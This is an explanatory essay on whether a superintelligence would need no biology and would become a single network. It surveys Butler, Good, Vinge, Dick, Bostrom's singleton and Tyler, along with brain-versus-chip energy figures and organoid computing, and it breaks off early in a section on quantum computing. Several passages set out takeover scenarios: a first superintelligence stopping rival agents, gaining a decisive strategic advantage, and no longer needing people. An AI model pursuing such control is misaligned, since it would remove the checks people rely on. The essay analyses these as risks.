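# Would advanced machine intelligence need no biology and become a single network?

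## The two claims and where they come from

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, whatever it is made of. People who imagine one often make two claims together. The first is that it would need no biology, because it would think with electronics, perceive through sensors and act through robots, and quantum computers might add to its power. The second is that it would be a single interconnected system, unlike the billions of separate minds on Earth today.

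Neither claim implies the other. If every thinking thing on Earth ran on silicon, but forty firms and governments each owned one and competed for chips, land and electricity, intelligence would use no biology but would not be unified. Writers on AI call such a world multipolar, meaning that several AI systems or groups hold comparable power. Conversely, a single controller might run the whole planet and still do part of its reasoning with living brain cells in glass dishes.

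The standard definition of superintelligence is compatible with both claims. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) described an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and said that it could be a digital computer, an ensemble of networked computers or "cultured cortical tissue" (brain tissue grown in a laboratory). In the revised text he also ruled out companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no single person can, they are not intellects and perform worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. So on Bostrom's definition a superintelligence may be a network, but linking many intelligent units does not automatically produce one.

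### What "no need for biology" can mean

When a pocket calculator multiplies two numbers, no living cell takes part, so it needs no biology *in the thinking*. Most people seem to mean "no biology" in this sense, and so does the term "postbiological". In a postbiological mind or civilisation, artificial systems do the thinking that living brains once did.

A system needs no biology *in the upkeep* only when machines do all the mining, manufacturing, installing, repairing and fuelling that keep it going. An automatic lighthouse can shine for months with nobody inside, but people still make its lamps and come out by boat to change them. A useful measure here is closure, the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a production system can make for itself, and the lighthouse has almost none.

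A machine is free of biology in a third sense, that of its *surroundings*, if it would run just as well on a planet where nothing had ever lived. A petrol engine would not. It has no living parts, and a robot mechanic could in principle service it, but it burns the remains of ancient organisms in oxygen that plants and algae released.

People can easily prove the claim in the first sense and then use it as if it held in all three. A calculator shows that thinking can be done without living cells, but it would be useless within a few years if people stopped making batteries.

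### What "one network" can mean

Most of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs that pass numbers through layers of simple units. Each link between two units has a *weight*, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the other. The weights start out random, so the output is nonsense at first. Training runs the network on an example, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After an enormous number of these shifts, the weights contain whatever the network has learned.

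The weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can load it onto a second machine or a ten-thousandth. Each running instance is a *copy*, and a new copy needs no schooling. Bostrom saw the importance of this early: once one AI had become eminent in some field, later ones could load its "synaptic weight-matrix" and perform at the same level immediately. (The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has since made shared weights central to his comparison of digital and biological minds.)

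An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. For example, an agent booking a trip to Lisbon can look up trains, compare fares, buy the ticket and try another card if the payment fails, while a chatbot that only writes text can suggest a route. A single set of weights can run as thousands of agents at once, each on a different task.

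Whether those thousands of agents are one system or thousands depends on which of four relations "one" refers to.

- *Connection*: the units exchange data. A telephone network connects friends, strangers and people who are at war with each other.
- *Shared knowledge*: the units hold the same learned knowledge. Two lawyers who studied the same textbooks have a good deal of this, even if they have never spoken.
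- *Shared goals*: the units want the same outcomes. The supporters of a football club all want the same result on Saturday, and nobody directs them.
- *Single control*: one process decides for all. A computer in the town hall sets every traffic light, and the lights decide nothing.

Each relation can hold without the others. The two lawyers may face each other in court. Two rival firms could run copies of the same freely available model and instruct them to outbid each other. The copies would then have no aims in common, despite their identical training. So evidence that AI systems are connected or share weights is not enough to show that they have the same aims or a single controller.

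### Where the ideas come from

The idea that machines might succeed people is older than the computer. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a half-playful letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, Samuel Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life beside the animal and the vegetable, one that human selection was improving faster than nature improves anything. He was sure that machines would one day "hold the real supremacy over the world", but he thought they would still need people to feed them, mend them, deal with their dead and attend to the "parturition of their young", by which he meant manufacture. Butler therefore expected machines to think without biology but to depend on it heavily for their upkeep. He allowed that they might eventually develop reproductive organs of their own, and noted that machinery already helped to make machinery. He wrote of machines as a race with many members,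 and nothing in the letter suggests that they would merge into one.

A century later, the British statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism that most later writers rely on. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, argued that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good (1965) gave a fuller version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

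The argument does not mention a material, and Good left the question open. He expected a vast artificial neural network, but he thought that early builders might conceivably use DNA, and he wondered whether a machine with "chemical artificial neurons" could feel pain. Good guessed that his machine, like the brain, would have to do a huge number of things in parallel. He suggested that many of its elements might carry tiny radio sets, with the tuning between two sets representing the strength of the connection between two neurons. These radios would link the parts of one machine, not form a world network, and the argument does not settle whether the world would have one such machine or many.

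Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the expected event its popular name, the technological singularity. His *Technological Singularity* (1993) lists four routes to intelligence beyond the human: computers that become "awake", large computer networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human mind. Only the first route clearly needs no living brains. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than relying on computers alone, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems.

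Vinge also gave an argument for the one-network claim. Human minds are separate partly because speech and writing carry very little compared with what goes on inside a head. He expected superhuman minds to communicate at far higher rates, so that "pieces of ego can be copied and merged", and he suggested that bandwidth might one day mark where one self stops and another begins. This is a better reason to expect blurred boundaries between minds than to expect a single mind, since Vinge also wrote that self-awareness would "grow or shrink" to fit the problem at hand, and something that merges so easily can presumably divide again.

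The no-biology claim got its most systematic defence from a historian of astronomy who was thinking about aliens. Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, asked what kind of intelligence the universe is likely to contain, and answered that most of it has probably gone beyond flesh and blood. (The roboticist Hans Moravec had already used the word "postbiological" for the Earth's own future in 1988.) Steven Dick's argument has three premises:

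1. Extraterrestrial civilisations, if there are any, could be very old. His estimates of the maximum age run from 1.7 billion to 8 billion years.
2. A technological civilisation lasts longer than 100 years, and probably much longer.
3. Over long periods cultural evolution overtakes biological evolution and produces something far beyond biological intelligence.

The third premise relies on Dick's Intelligence Principle, which holds that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved", because a society that declines to improve it loses out to those that do. Dick classes civilisations with lifetimes under 100 years as biological, those between 100 and 1,000 years as a mix of people and machines, and those beyond 1,000 years as almost certainly postbiological. If the biological phase takes up about a thousand years of a civilisation's billion-year lifetime, only one civilisation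 in a million is biological at any given time.

That last figure depends on uncertain inputs, as Dick acknowledged. Humanity is the only known case and is evidence only that a civilisation with radio can last about a century, while the one-in-a-million ratio requires civilisations that survive for something like a billion years. Dick conceded that there is no accepted theory of cultural evolution, so his third premise extrapolates from current trends. He also assumed that machines can match human intelligence. His postbiologicals would repair and reproduce themselves and tolerate vacuum and radiation, so they would need no biology in any of the three senses. He wrote about them in the plural throughout and imagined them signalling to one another across the galaxy.

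The other claim has a technical term, *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005; published in a philosophy journal the following year) defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and could control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic without any machine intelligence. A singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain many different agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal state does.

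Single control is the obvious way to get a singleton, but Bostrom would also count all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures together as one agency if they came to hold fundamentally the same values.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. His main evidence was historical: human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. The trend is real, but even the largest states have had rivals, and going from a few large units to one is a different kind of step from units getting larger. He also noted that surveillance would help a singleton to form, while cryptography might hinder it. In a contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), he left open whether the arrival of superintelligence would be "abrupt and singular, or more gradual and multi-polar".

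Tim Tyler's undated online essay *The Second Superintelligence* is blunter. It describes a future in which a single large organism fills the whole living world, does not reproduce, and replaces natural selection in deciding what evolves next. Tyler expects superintelligent machines to bring this about. He argues that an agent with goals has reason to stop any agent with different goals from establishing itself. The first superintelligence would spread everywhere before a second could get going, because organisations such as Google and the US National Security Agency keep their best methods secret, and one of them will probably pull ahead. A natural objection is that companies have goals too and have not fused into one. Tyler replies that companies do merge, that competition regulators hold them back, and that no regulator has yet faced a superintelligent opponent.

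Tyler's argument for a single network depends on how far the first superintelligence is ahead of the second. He admits that two might arise at about the same time, and that many could form at once and compete for an extended period if academics or an open-source project released the technology. He thinks both cases are unlikely, the second partly because he considers building a superintelligence a very complex problem, though he does not rule it out. But two teams can solve a very hard problem at nearly the same time. The organism he describes unites "all living things", so Tyler, the plainest advocate of one network, does not claim that it would need no biology.

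### The premises of the combined claim

The two claims in full are that a superintelligence would need no biology in any of the three senses and that one process would end up in control, and believing both requires accepting a chain of premises.

1. Electronic hardware can match and then exceed what a brain does, on an amount of energy that somebody can supply.
2. Quantum computers make up the difference wherever ordinary chips fall short.
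3. Sensors, robots and factories can build and maintain the whole system without human labour.
4. The machines can do without a living world around them, which James Lovelock, for one, disputed in his book *Novacene*.
5. Copies of one system can pool what each of them learns, so that they do not drift apart.
6. Large numbers of connected agents work together, and do not obstruct or mislead one another.
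7. Rival systems with different owners and aims find it worth their while to merge.
8. Failing a merger, one system outgrows all the others and gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to take complete control of the world if it chooses.
9. Distance, and the delay that it puts on every signal, does not break the system up into parts that decide for themselves.

If ordinary chips are enough, the claim doesn't need quantum computers, and it needs only a merger or a runaway leader, not both. That leaves seven of the nine steps. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, and they were independent, all seven would hold with probability 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. The 90 per cent is only an illustration, and the steps are surely not independent, because a system that can build its own factories is also better placed to outgrow its rivals. This raises the joint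 probability. Still, a person can find every step plausible and reasonably doubt the whole claim.

The answer matters for catastrophic risk because each claim, if true, removes a safeguard. Butler expected machines to treat people kindly, as people on the whole treat their horses and dogs, because the machines' "existence is as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals". But farmers kept far fewer horses once tractors pulled the ploughs. Similarly, a system that could run its own mines and power stations would have lost one practical reason to keep people. It might still value people for themselves, and Dick thought that postbiological minds would study emerging biological cultures out of a desire for knowledge. But these reasons depend on the system's goals, whereas almost any system that needed people to maintain it would have a reason to keep them alive.

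Unity removes outside checks. Bostrom observed that when one state among many goes bad, others may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, and better examples abroad may inspire reform. None of this works against a bad singleton, because there is no outside. The two safeguards, outside checks and dependence on people, can also fail separately. A unified system that still relied on people to run its power stations would have to bargain with them. Several systems that didn't need people might restrain one another, though that would not necessarily make people safer.

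## Electronic hardware compared with the brain

The first premise of the combined claim is that electronics can outperform a brain without needing more energy than anyone could supply. This premise is only about whether the thinking itself requires biology.

Thinking is unlikely to involve a computation that electronics cannot perform, though a digital machine might need far more time or energy for it. Most of the serious disagreement is about this extra time and energy. One reason to suspect that brains can compute things chips cannot is that neurons work partly with smoothly varying quantities such as voltages, which in theory can hold unlimited information. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) covers the mathematics of analog computers, which represent numbers by physical quantities instead of digits. An ideal analog device with perfectly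 exact values could solve problems that no digital computer can. But if its answers have to survive tiny disturbances, it can solve exactly the same problems as an ordinary computer. Brains are noisy, so whatever they compute reliably has to survive disturbances too.

### The standard list of advantages

Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) surveys the advantages a mind running on a computer might have over a human one. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a similar list, which AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. The main entries are below, with Bostrom's figures.

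| | Human brain | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching speed | about 200 Hz at peak | about 2 GHz |
| Signal speed | up to 120 metres a second | up to the speed of light, 300 million metres a second |
| Size | under 100 billion neurons, limited by skull and metabolism | a warehouse or more |
| Working memory | four or five items | as much as the builder installs |
| Reliability | noisy cells, fatigue within hours, decay within decades | more reliable switches that do not tire |
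| Editing | very difficult | easy to try out, copy and undo |

Signal speed matters partly because it limits size. Bostrom calculated that if a signal must be able to travel between any two parts of a system and back within 10 milliseconds, a brain could occupy no more than about 0.11 cubic metres, the volume of a ball about 60 centimetres across. An electronic system could be as big as a dwarf planet, roughly a thousand kilometres across.

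The advantage in long-term memory is harder to estimate. Bostrom cited an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, less than a cheap smartphone. In *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the physical limits of brains and chips, Cannell (2022) estimates that each synapse (the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another) stores about five bits. With 10¹⁴ synapses or more, this comes to at least 500 trillion bits. Bostrom's figure is closer to what people can recall, while Cannell's is closer to what the tissue could physically hold. Even the larger amount would fit cheaply on a few hard disks, but hardware that could access it quickly would be expensive.

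Sotala put the most emphasis on a digital mind's ability to edit itself. With access to its own code, it could make thousands of copies of itself, change something different in each, test them at length and delete the ones that did no better. He cited a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. But he also noted that a mind has to understand its own design to know which changes are sensible. Today's neural networks are easy to alter but hard to understand, so they have only part of this advantage.

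### Why faster switches do not mean equally fast thoughts

A transistor switching at 2 GHz operates ten million times as fast as a neuron firing at 200 Hz. A machine that thought ten million times faster than a person would do a year's thinking in about three seconds. No existing AI system comes close to this, because a neuron firing involves much more work than a transistor switching. A neuron in the parts of the brain that handle learning and decisions receives potential inputs from about 10,000 others, according to Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*. So even a crude imitation of one neuron takes thousands of multiplications and additions, each of which takes many transistors.

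A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the simplest designs, each token requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, so a model with a trillion weights needs about two trillion operations per token. A single circuit performing one operation per tick of a 2 GHz clock would take nearly 17 minutes to produce each token.

Chips avoid this by doing a huge number of operations at once. NVIDIA rates its Rubin GPU (GPUs are the chips that run most large AI models) at 17.5 quadrillion eight-bit operations a second, which cuts the arithmetic for that token to about a tenth of a millisecond. But the chip must first move the weights from memory to its arithmetic circuits. It has 288 gigabytes of memory and can read 19.2 terabytes a second, so reading a full memory once takes 15 milliseconds. A model that fills its chips and uses every weight for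 every token can therefore produce at most about 67 tokens a second for any one user, however fast the transistors switch. People speak at two or three words a second, so the machine is perhaps twenty or thirty times faster at producing language, which is a large lead but far less than ten millionfold.

The owner can make a model faster by buying more chips and spreading the model over them, which leaves each chip with less to read. Many models also reduce the reading by using only a fraction of their weights for each token. Adding hardware brings diminishing returns, however. Sotala cited Amdahl's law, under which *n* processors speed up a task by a factor of 1/((1−*f*) + *f*/*n*) if a fraction *f* of it can run in parallel. With 95 per cent of the work in parallel, a thousand processors give a speed-up of about 20. Extra hardware is often more useful for working on a bigger problem, or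 for following more trains of thought at once, than for finishing one thought sooner.

Raising the clock speed also takes more power. Ulmann and colleagues note that clock speeds have stayed at a few gigahertz for about two decades because going from 3 to 6 GHz typically more than doubles the power, all of which becomes heat on a small piece of silicon. Cannell thinks heat also explains why brains are slow. He estimates that a brain-like device would use about 10 watts at a thousand cycles a second, 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion. A brain-sized object giving off 10 megawatts would be hotter than the surface of the Sun.

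A machine does not have to fit inside a skull, however. If those 10 megawatts were spread through a hall 100 metres wide, ordinary engineering could handle the cooling. Signals at half the speed of light would cross the hall in less than a microsecond, whereas the fastest nerve fibres need about a millisecond to carry a signal across 10 centimetres of brain. So physics seems to allow thinking a thousand times faster than ours, provided that somebody can build fast circuits that store memory where they compute, as a brain does. Nobody has built such circuits on that scale. A much smaller advantage would still matter, since a mind that runs 10 per cent faster gains more than a month of thinking every year.

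### The energy cost of a thought

The brain is about 2 per cent of a person's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, or closer to half in infants, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025). An organ that uses so much energy has presumably been under strong evolutionary pressure not to waste it. The brain runs on about 20 watts. If signals cross its synapses roughly 10¹⁴ times a second, each crossing uses 20 ÷ 10¹⁴, or 2×10⁻¹³ joules.

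Physics sets a minimum on the energy needed for computing. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and the lost distinction must pass into the surroundings as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that this heat is at least *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this Landauer limit is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules.

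According to NVIDIA's specification, a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs would perform 7×10²⁰ eight-bit operations a second, using 1.4×10⁻¹³ joules for each. The previous generation, Blackwell Ultra, performs 5×10¹⁵ such operations a second on up to 1,400 watts, according to Wccftech.

| Event | Energy in joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at body temperature | 3×10⁻²¹ | 1 |
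| One operation, Rubin site | 1.4×10⁻¹³ | about 50 million |
| One synaptic event | 2×10⁻¹³ | about 70 million |
| One operation, Blackwell Ultra chip | 2.8×10⁻¹³ | about 90 million |

The rows don't show that chips have caught up with brains, because they count different things. A chip operation is one multiplication or one addition, and a weighted signal needs both. The chip figures are the maker's peak rates, and a Rubin GPU reaches its peak only if it uses every byte it reads from memory about 900 times. The 2×10⁻¹³ joules for a synaptic event cover everything the brain does, including storing the weight, fetching it (over no distance, because the synapse is the memory), carrying the signal, learning from it and keeping the cells alive. A synapse also uses little energy when no signal arrives, while a chip usually multiplies by the zeros as well. Nobody knows how much arithmetic one synaptic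 event is equivalent to. Chiel and colleagues write that there is no agreed biological equivalent of a chip operation yet, and that one may be hard to define because brains are analog.

Brains and electronic hardware both use most of their energy to move information. Levy and Calvert (2021) found that communication in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses 35 times as much energy as computation (*Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*). An earlier version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives the figures as 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. The ratio depends on what counts as computation, and it was just over 20 in Levy and Calvert (2020), *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*. The imbalance can be much larger in chips. Adding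 two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, and fetching them from memory can take about 64,000 times as much, according to figures from a review cited in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*.

An artificial network with 10¹⁴ one-byte weights, about one per synapse, would fill the memory of about 350 Rubin GPUs, whose share of NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site is about 870 kilowatts. A single copy running at 67 steps a second would use over 40,000 times the power of a brain, with most of its arithmetic circuits idle until weights arrived from memory. But about 450 copies of the network can use each fetched weight at once, which reduces the power to about 2 kilowatts per copy. The real saving would be smaller, because each copy also needs memory for its own work in progress. Owners of present hardware therefore have an incentive to run many copies of the same weights, which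 is shared knowledge in the terms of the first section.

At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, drawing 2 kilowatts costs 20 cents an hour. Even the lone network, at 870 kilowatts, would cost about 87 dollars an hour to power, which is less than many lawyers charge for an hour of work.

### How much computing a brain does

One weight per synapse was an assumption, and the most careful attempt to replace it with an estimate is a report that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote after consulting more than 30 experts. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, used four methods:

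- count the signals crossing synapses and multiply by the operations that each might need
- take a part of the brain whose job machines already do, such as the retina, and scale up
- divide the brain's energy budget by the Landauer limit to get a ceiling
- infer computing power from how much information the brain moves around, which he discussed only briefly

He gave the most weight to counting signals, which suggests that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second would be enough. The ceiling comes from dividing the brain's 20 watts by the 3×10⁻²¹ joules needed to erase a bit, which allows about 7×10²¹ erasures a second. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough, and put the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent.

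At the Rubin site's peak efficiency, 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 140 watts, and 10¹⁷ about 14 kilowatts. Even 10²¹ would take about 140 megawatts, less than two of the sites NVIDIA describes would use. So somebody could supply enough power for almost any of Carlsmith's estimates.

Those numbers are less reliable than they look. Carlsmith called them back-of-the-envelope calculations and warned that his choice of experts may have biased them downwards. They also leave out memory and how fast it can be accessed, which the 870-kilowatt example shows can matter more than arithmetic, and they assume the right software, which may be very hard to create.

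Chiel and colleagues report a very different figure. Two researchers, one of whom co-wrote the review, estimated that mimicking a human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. Their benchmark was the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in realistic biological detail. This estimate and Carlsmith's do not really conflict, because simulating every membrane and ion channel is a different task from doing what the brain does, and superintelligence requires only the latter. Still, neuroscience can't yet rule out that some of that biological detail is essential to intelligence, in which case Carlsmith's range would be too low.

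### Whether the brain is already near the limit

A synaptic event uses tens of millions of times as much energy as the Landauer limit, but Cannell argues that machines could not close most of that gap. A switch that uses only the Landauer minimum gives the wrong answer half the time, so a usable bit takes roughly 5 to 50 times more energy. He holds that a signal in an ordinary wire uses about this much again for every nanometre or so it travels, which alone brings the brain's wiring to between 0.1 and 1 watt. He treats a synaptic event as a multiplication with eight-bit precision, which needs about 100,000 charged particles to keep noise from swamping the result and adds another 0.1 to 1 watt. He takes the brain to use about 10 watts, so this total leaves room for roughly a tenfold improvement at its present size.

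Levy and Calvert, by contrast, estimate that a neuron's computation uses 10⁸ times the minimum possible energy per bit. Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counts. A synaptic event uses far more energy than necessary if it handles only one bit. But if it performs a precise multiplication, that precision requires 100,000 particles, which accounts for five of the eight orders of magnitude.

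The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the eight-bit assumption. Random noise shrinks with the square root of the number of particles, so each extra bit of precision takes four times as many. Eight bits need about 65,000 particles, while five bits, which Cannell cites as a measured average for synapses, need only about 1,000. He answers that the most precise synapses account for most of the energy use. That may be right, but the conclusion then depends on how precision is distributed across synapses, which neuroscientists know poorly.

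Commenters on LessWrong, the forum where Cannell published, also criticised his treatment of wires. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit but not for moving one, so the energy needed per nanometre depends on the type of wire and is not a law of nature. Cannell accepts that his bound doesn't apply to light signals and superconductors, but thinks them impractical over the tiny distances inside a chip.

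Recent progress in chips fits his pessimism fairly well. By Wccftech's figures, an eight-bit operation on Hopper, the GPU generation before Blackwell, took about 3.5×10⁻¹³ joules. The Rubin site is only two and a half times more efficient, though its figure includes the rest of the site's power use. Much of the advertised progress comes from using numbers with fewer bits.

If Cannell is right, conventional chips will have achieved most of their possible improvement by the time a machine matches the brain's energy efficiency, so an AI that designed better chips would soon reach physical limits. This affects how quickly one system could outgrow others. It matters much less for whether superintelligence needs living matter, because a machine that is less efficient than a brain can simply be larger and use more power, such as a hundred megawatts, which would be enough to power five million brains.

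### Learning from little data

The brain's clearest remaining advantage is that it learns with far less energy and data. *Mortal Computation* (2023), a paper by the computer scientist Alexander Ororbia and the neuroscientist Karl Friston, gives 1,287 megawatt-hours as the energy used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020. A brain running at 20 watts for 30 years uses about 5 megawatt-hours. Someone who listened to speech for eight hours a day over those years would hear around 800 million words, while NVIDIA uses 100 trillion tokens as its example of a large training run. A person also has eyes, a body and an evolutionary inheritance, so the comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap in data of more than 100,000 times.

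Chiel and colleagues note that people and animals often learn from a single experience, but AI systems typically do not. (A language model can pick up a new pattern from one example in its instructions, but this doesn't change its weights.) They suggest that training treats all data as equally important, so a fact counts for more only if it appears more often, whereas an animal learns what is worth remembering from pain, pleasure and effort. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, look for lessons in the brain's architecture, signalling and learning rules. They add that the brain's energy use hardly changes with what it is doing, and suggest that its background activity, which continues at rest, does useful work in advance.

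Engineers can copy much of this without using any cells. Intel's Loihi 2 chip already communicates in brief spikes, as neurons do, and stays quiet otherwise. Both reviews argue for borrowing the brain's design, and neither gives a reason to think that the design works only in living tissue. A digital model also needs to be trained only once. Training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, enough to power about 245 human brains through 30 years of life and education, but the resulting weights could run on any number of machines.

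### Giving up copies to save energy

Making weights copyable takes extra energy. The same weights work on every chip only if all the chips behave identically, which requires precise manufacturing and enough power to keep noise from flipping any bits. In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton described an alternative called mortal computation, in which the learned knowledge works only on the device that learned it. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) quotes him as saying that such a computation "dies with the hardware".

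One way to build analog hardware is as a grid of wires with a small adjustable resistor at each crossing. A voltage on one wire drives a current through the resistor equal to the voltage multiplied by the resistor's conductance, so the resistor both stores a weight and does the multiplication. Currents that meet on the same wire add up, and the weights never have to be moved. But cheap resistors all differ slightly, in ways nobody measures exactly. Training adjusts each device until it works with its own resistors, so the same settings may produce useless results on the device next to it.

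Ororbia and Friston think that artificial general intelligence may require something like this. They argue that moving data between a processor and separate memory takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic, and that a machine that computes where it stores its data avoids this power use. They also argue, more philosophically, that living things have to keep themselves going in surroundings that could destroy them, and that intelligence grows out of that effort. On this view, a mind that nothing can kill would lack the drive behind adaptive behaviour.

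Saving energy is a good reason to put memory and processing together. It is a weaker reason for mortality, because a chip can compute in its own memory and still use standard, copyable weights. The argument from survival is less convincing because systems with nothing to lose can do more than simple tasks. Language models, for example, have no metabolism to protect and already write working programs. This suggests that much of intelligence does not depend on the threat of death, even if some kinds of robust behaviour do.

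Mortality would also be a drawback for a builder who wanted many units. Ten thousand mortal machines could not average their weights, so each would need its own training or would have to learn from the others' behaviour. A superintelligence might well accept this for a small sensor that has to run for years on a battery, but using mortal hardware for its main store of knowledge would give up one of the largest advantages on Bostrom's list.

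### Computing with living neurons

Living neurons are mortal hardware, and several laboratories have tried to compute with them. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs published the DishBrain experiment. They grew roughly 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip covered in electrodes and connected the culture to a simulated game of *Pong*. Some electrodes stimulated the cells in a pattern that depended on the ball's position, and the cells' activity in other regions moved the paddle. The culture received a predictable burst of stimulation when the paddle hit the ball and random stimulation when it missed. This feedback design came from Friston, a co-author, whose theory holds that neural systems act to make their inputs more predictable.

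Rallies grew longer within about five minutes of play, but not in control cultures that received no feedback. The improvement was modest, and play remained poor. The paper's title claimed that the neurons "exhibit sentience", and a group of other neuroscientists objected in print that nothing in the results supported this.

In 2023, Hongwei Cai and colleagues described Brainoware, a system that used a brain organoid, a small ball of human brain tissue grown from stem cells. The researchers turned 240 recordings of eight speakers pronouncing Japanese vowels into patterns of electrical pulses, sent them into the organoid and trained an ordinary computer program to identify the speaker from the organoid's response. Accuracy rose from about 51 per cent to about 78 per cent over two days, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. The improvement stopped when a drug blocked the organoid's ability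 to change its connections, so the tissue itself seems to have been learning, although the system still needed the computer program to identify the speaker.

In 2025 Moein Khajehnejad and colleagues compared DishBrain cultures with standard learning algorithms at *Pong* and found that the cultures improved more than the algorithms when both had little time to play. With enough play, the algorithms master the game, which no culture has done. In 2026 Ash Robbins and colleagues reported that mouse organoids had learned to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart. When the training signals depended on how the organoid had been doing, it met the standard for good performance in slightly under half of the training rounds, compared with about one in twenty when the signals were random. The skill faded after a rest of less than an hour.

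In 2025, Cortical Labs began selling the CL1, a self-contained neuron computer, for about $35,000. Its built-in life-support system feeds the cells, removes their waste and keeps them at the right temperature for up to six months. The company said a rack of 30 uses 850 to 1,000 watts, or around 30 watts per unit. A whole human brain uses less power and has about 100,000 times as many neurons. Nearly all of the CL1's power goes to the equipment around the neurons, which does work that the body does in a person.

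A machine that could choose its own parts would have little reason to pick neurons today. Cultured neurons may learn quickly from a few examples, but they forget and die within months, and nobody can read out what one culture has learned and load it into another. Larger, longer-lived tissue could make neurons more competitive, since a brain runs on only 20 watts. A superintelligence might then use living tissue to save energy, even though it could think without it.

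### Consciousness

Some philosophers and scientists hold that a machine without biology would lack consciousness, meaning that it would not feel like anything to be that machine. John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that running a program is not enough for a mind. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and using a rulebook to write replies that pass for a native speaker's, though he understands none of them. Searle thought that brains produce minds through their particular causal powers, and that a computer simulation of a brain would not understand anything, just as a simulation of a storm does not make anyone wet.

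The neuroscientist Anil Seth takes a related position in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He thinks that the brain's basic function is to predict and regulate the state of a living body, that conscious experience is rooted in this function, and that what a brain does may be impossible to separate from what it is made of. He presents this as a serious possibility, not as something he has proved.

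Kleiner reaches a similar conclusion by logic, starting from the opposing view that consciousness is a kind of computation. He argues that any system that runs a program must be able to carry out the basic instructions the program is built from. Some animals are presumably conscious but cannot carry out such instructions, so consciousness can't be a program and must be a mortal computation. The first step is the weak point, because an animal might perform a programmable computation without being programmable. A circuit that can only add, for example, computes the same sums as an adding program but cannot run programs. Kleiner allows that ordinary computers might somehow realise a mortal computation.

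These doubts about machine consciousness do not affect what a machine could do. Superintelligence is measured by performance, and Searle assumes in his Chinese room argument that the room gives the right answers. A system that designs a better battery has designed it whether or not it is conscious. A lack of consciousness would limit capability only if some task required consciousness, so that unconscious machines kept failing at it however much hardware they had. Neither Searle nor Seth bases his argument on such a task. If they are right, a postbiological civilisation could be enormously capable without any conscious members.

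## What quantum computers would add

Ordinary chips seem able to do the thinking without living cells, so quantum computers matter to the no-biology claim only where those chips fall short. But many people expect a superintelligence to run on quantum computers. For example, Herzog and Herzog (2025) write in *Superintelligence* that a quantum computer could be a medium for superintelligence "incomparable to classical AI", where "classical" means running on ordinary digital electronics. This expectation often comes from misunderstanding how quantum computers work.

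### How a quantum computer finds an answer

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum equivalent, has two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Measuring the qubit gives either 0 or 1, and the probability of each is the square of its amplitude. For example, a qubit with amplitudes of 0.6 and −0.8 gives 0 in 36 per cent of cases and 1 in 64 per cent. The measurement destroys the original amplitudes.

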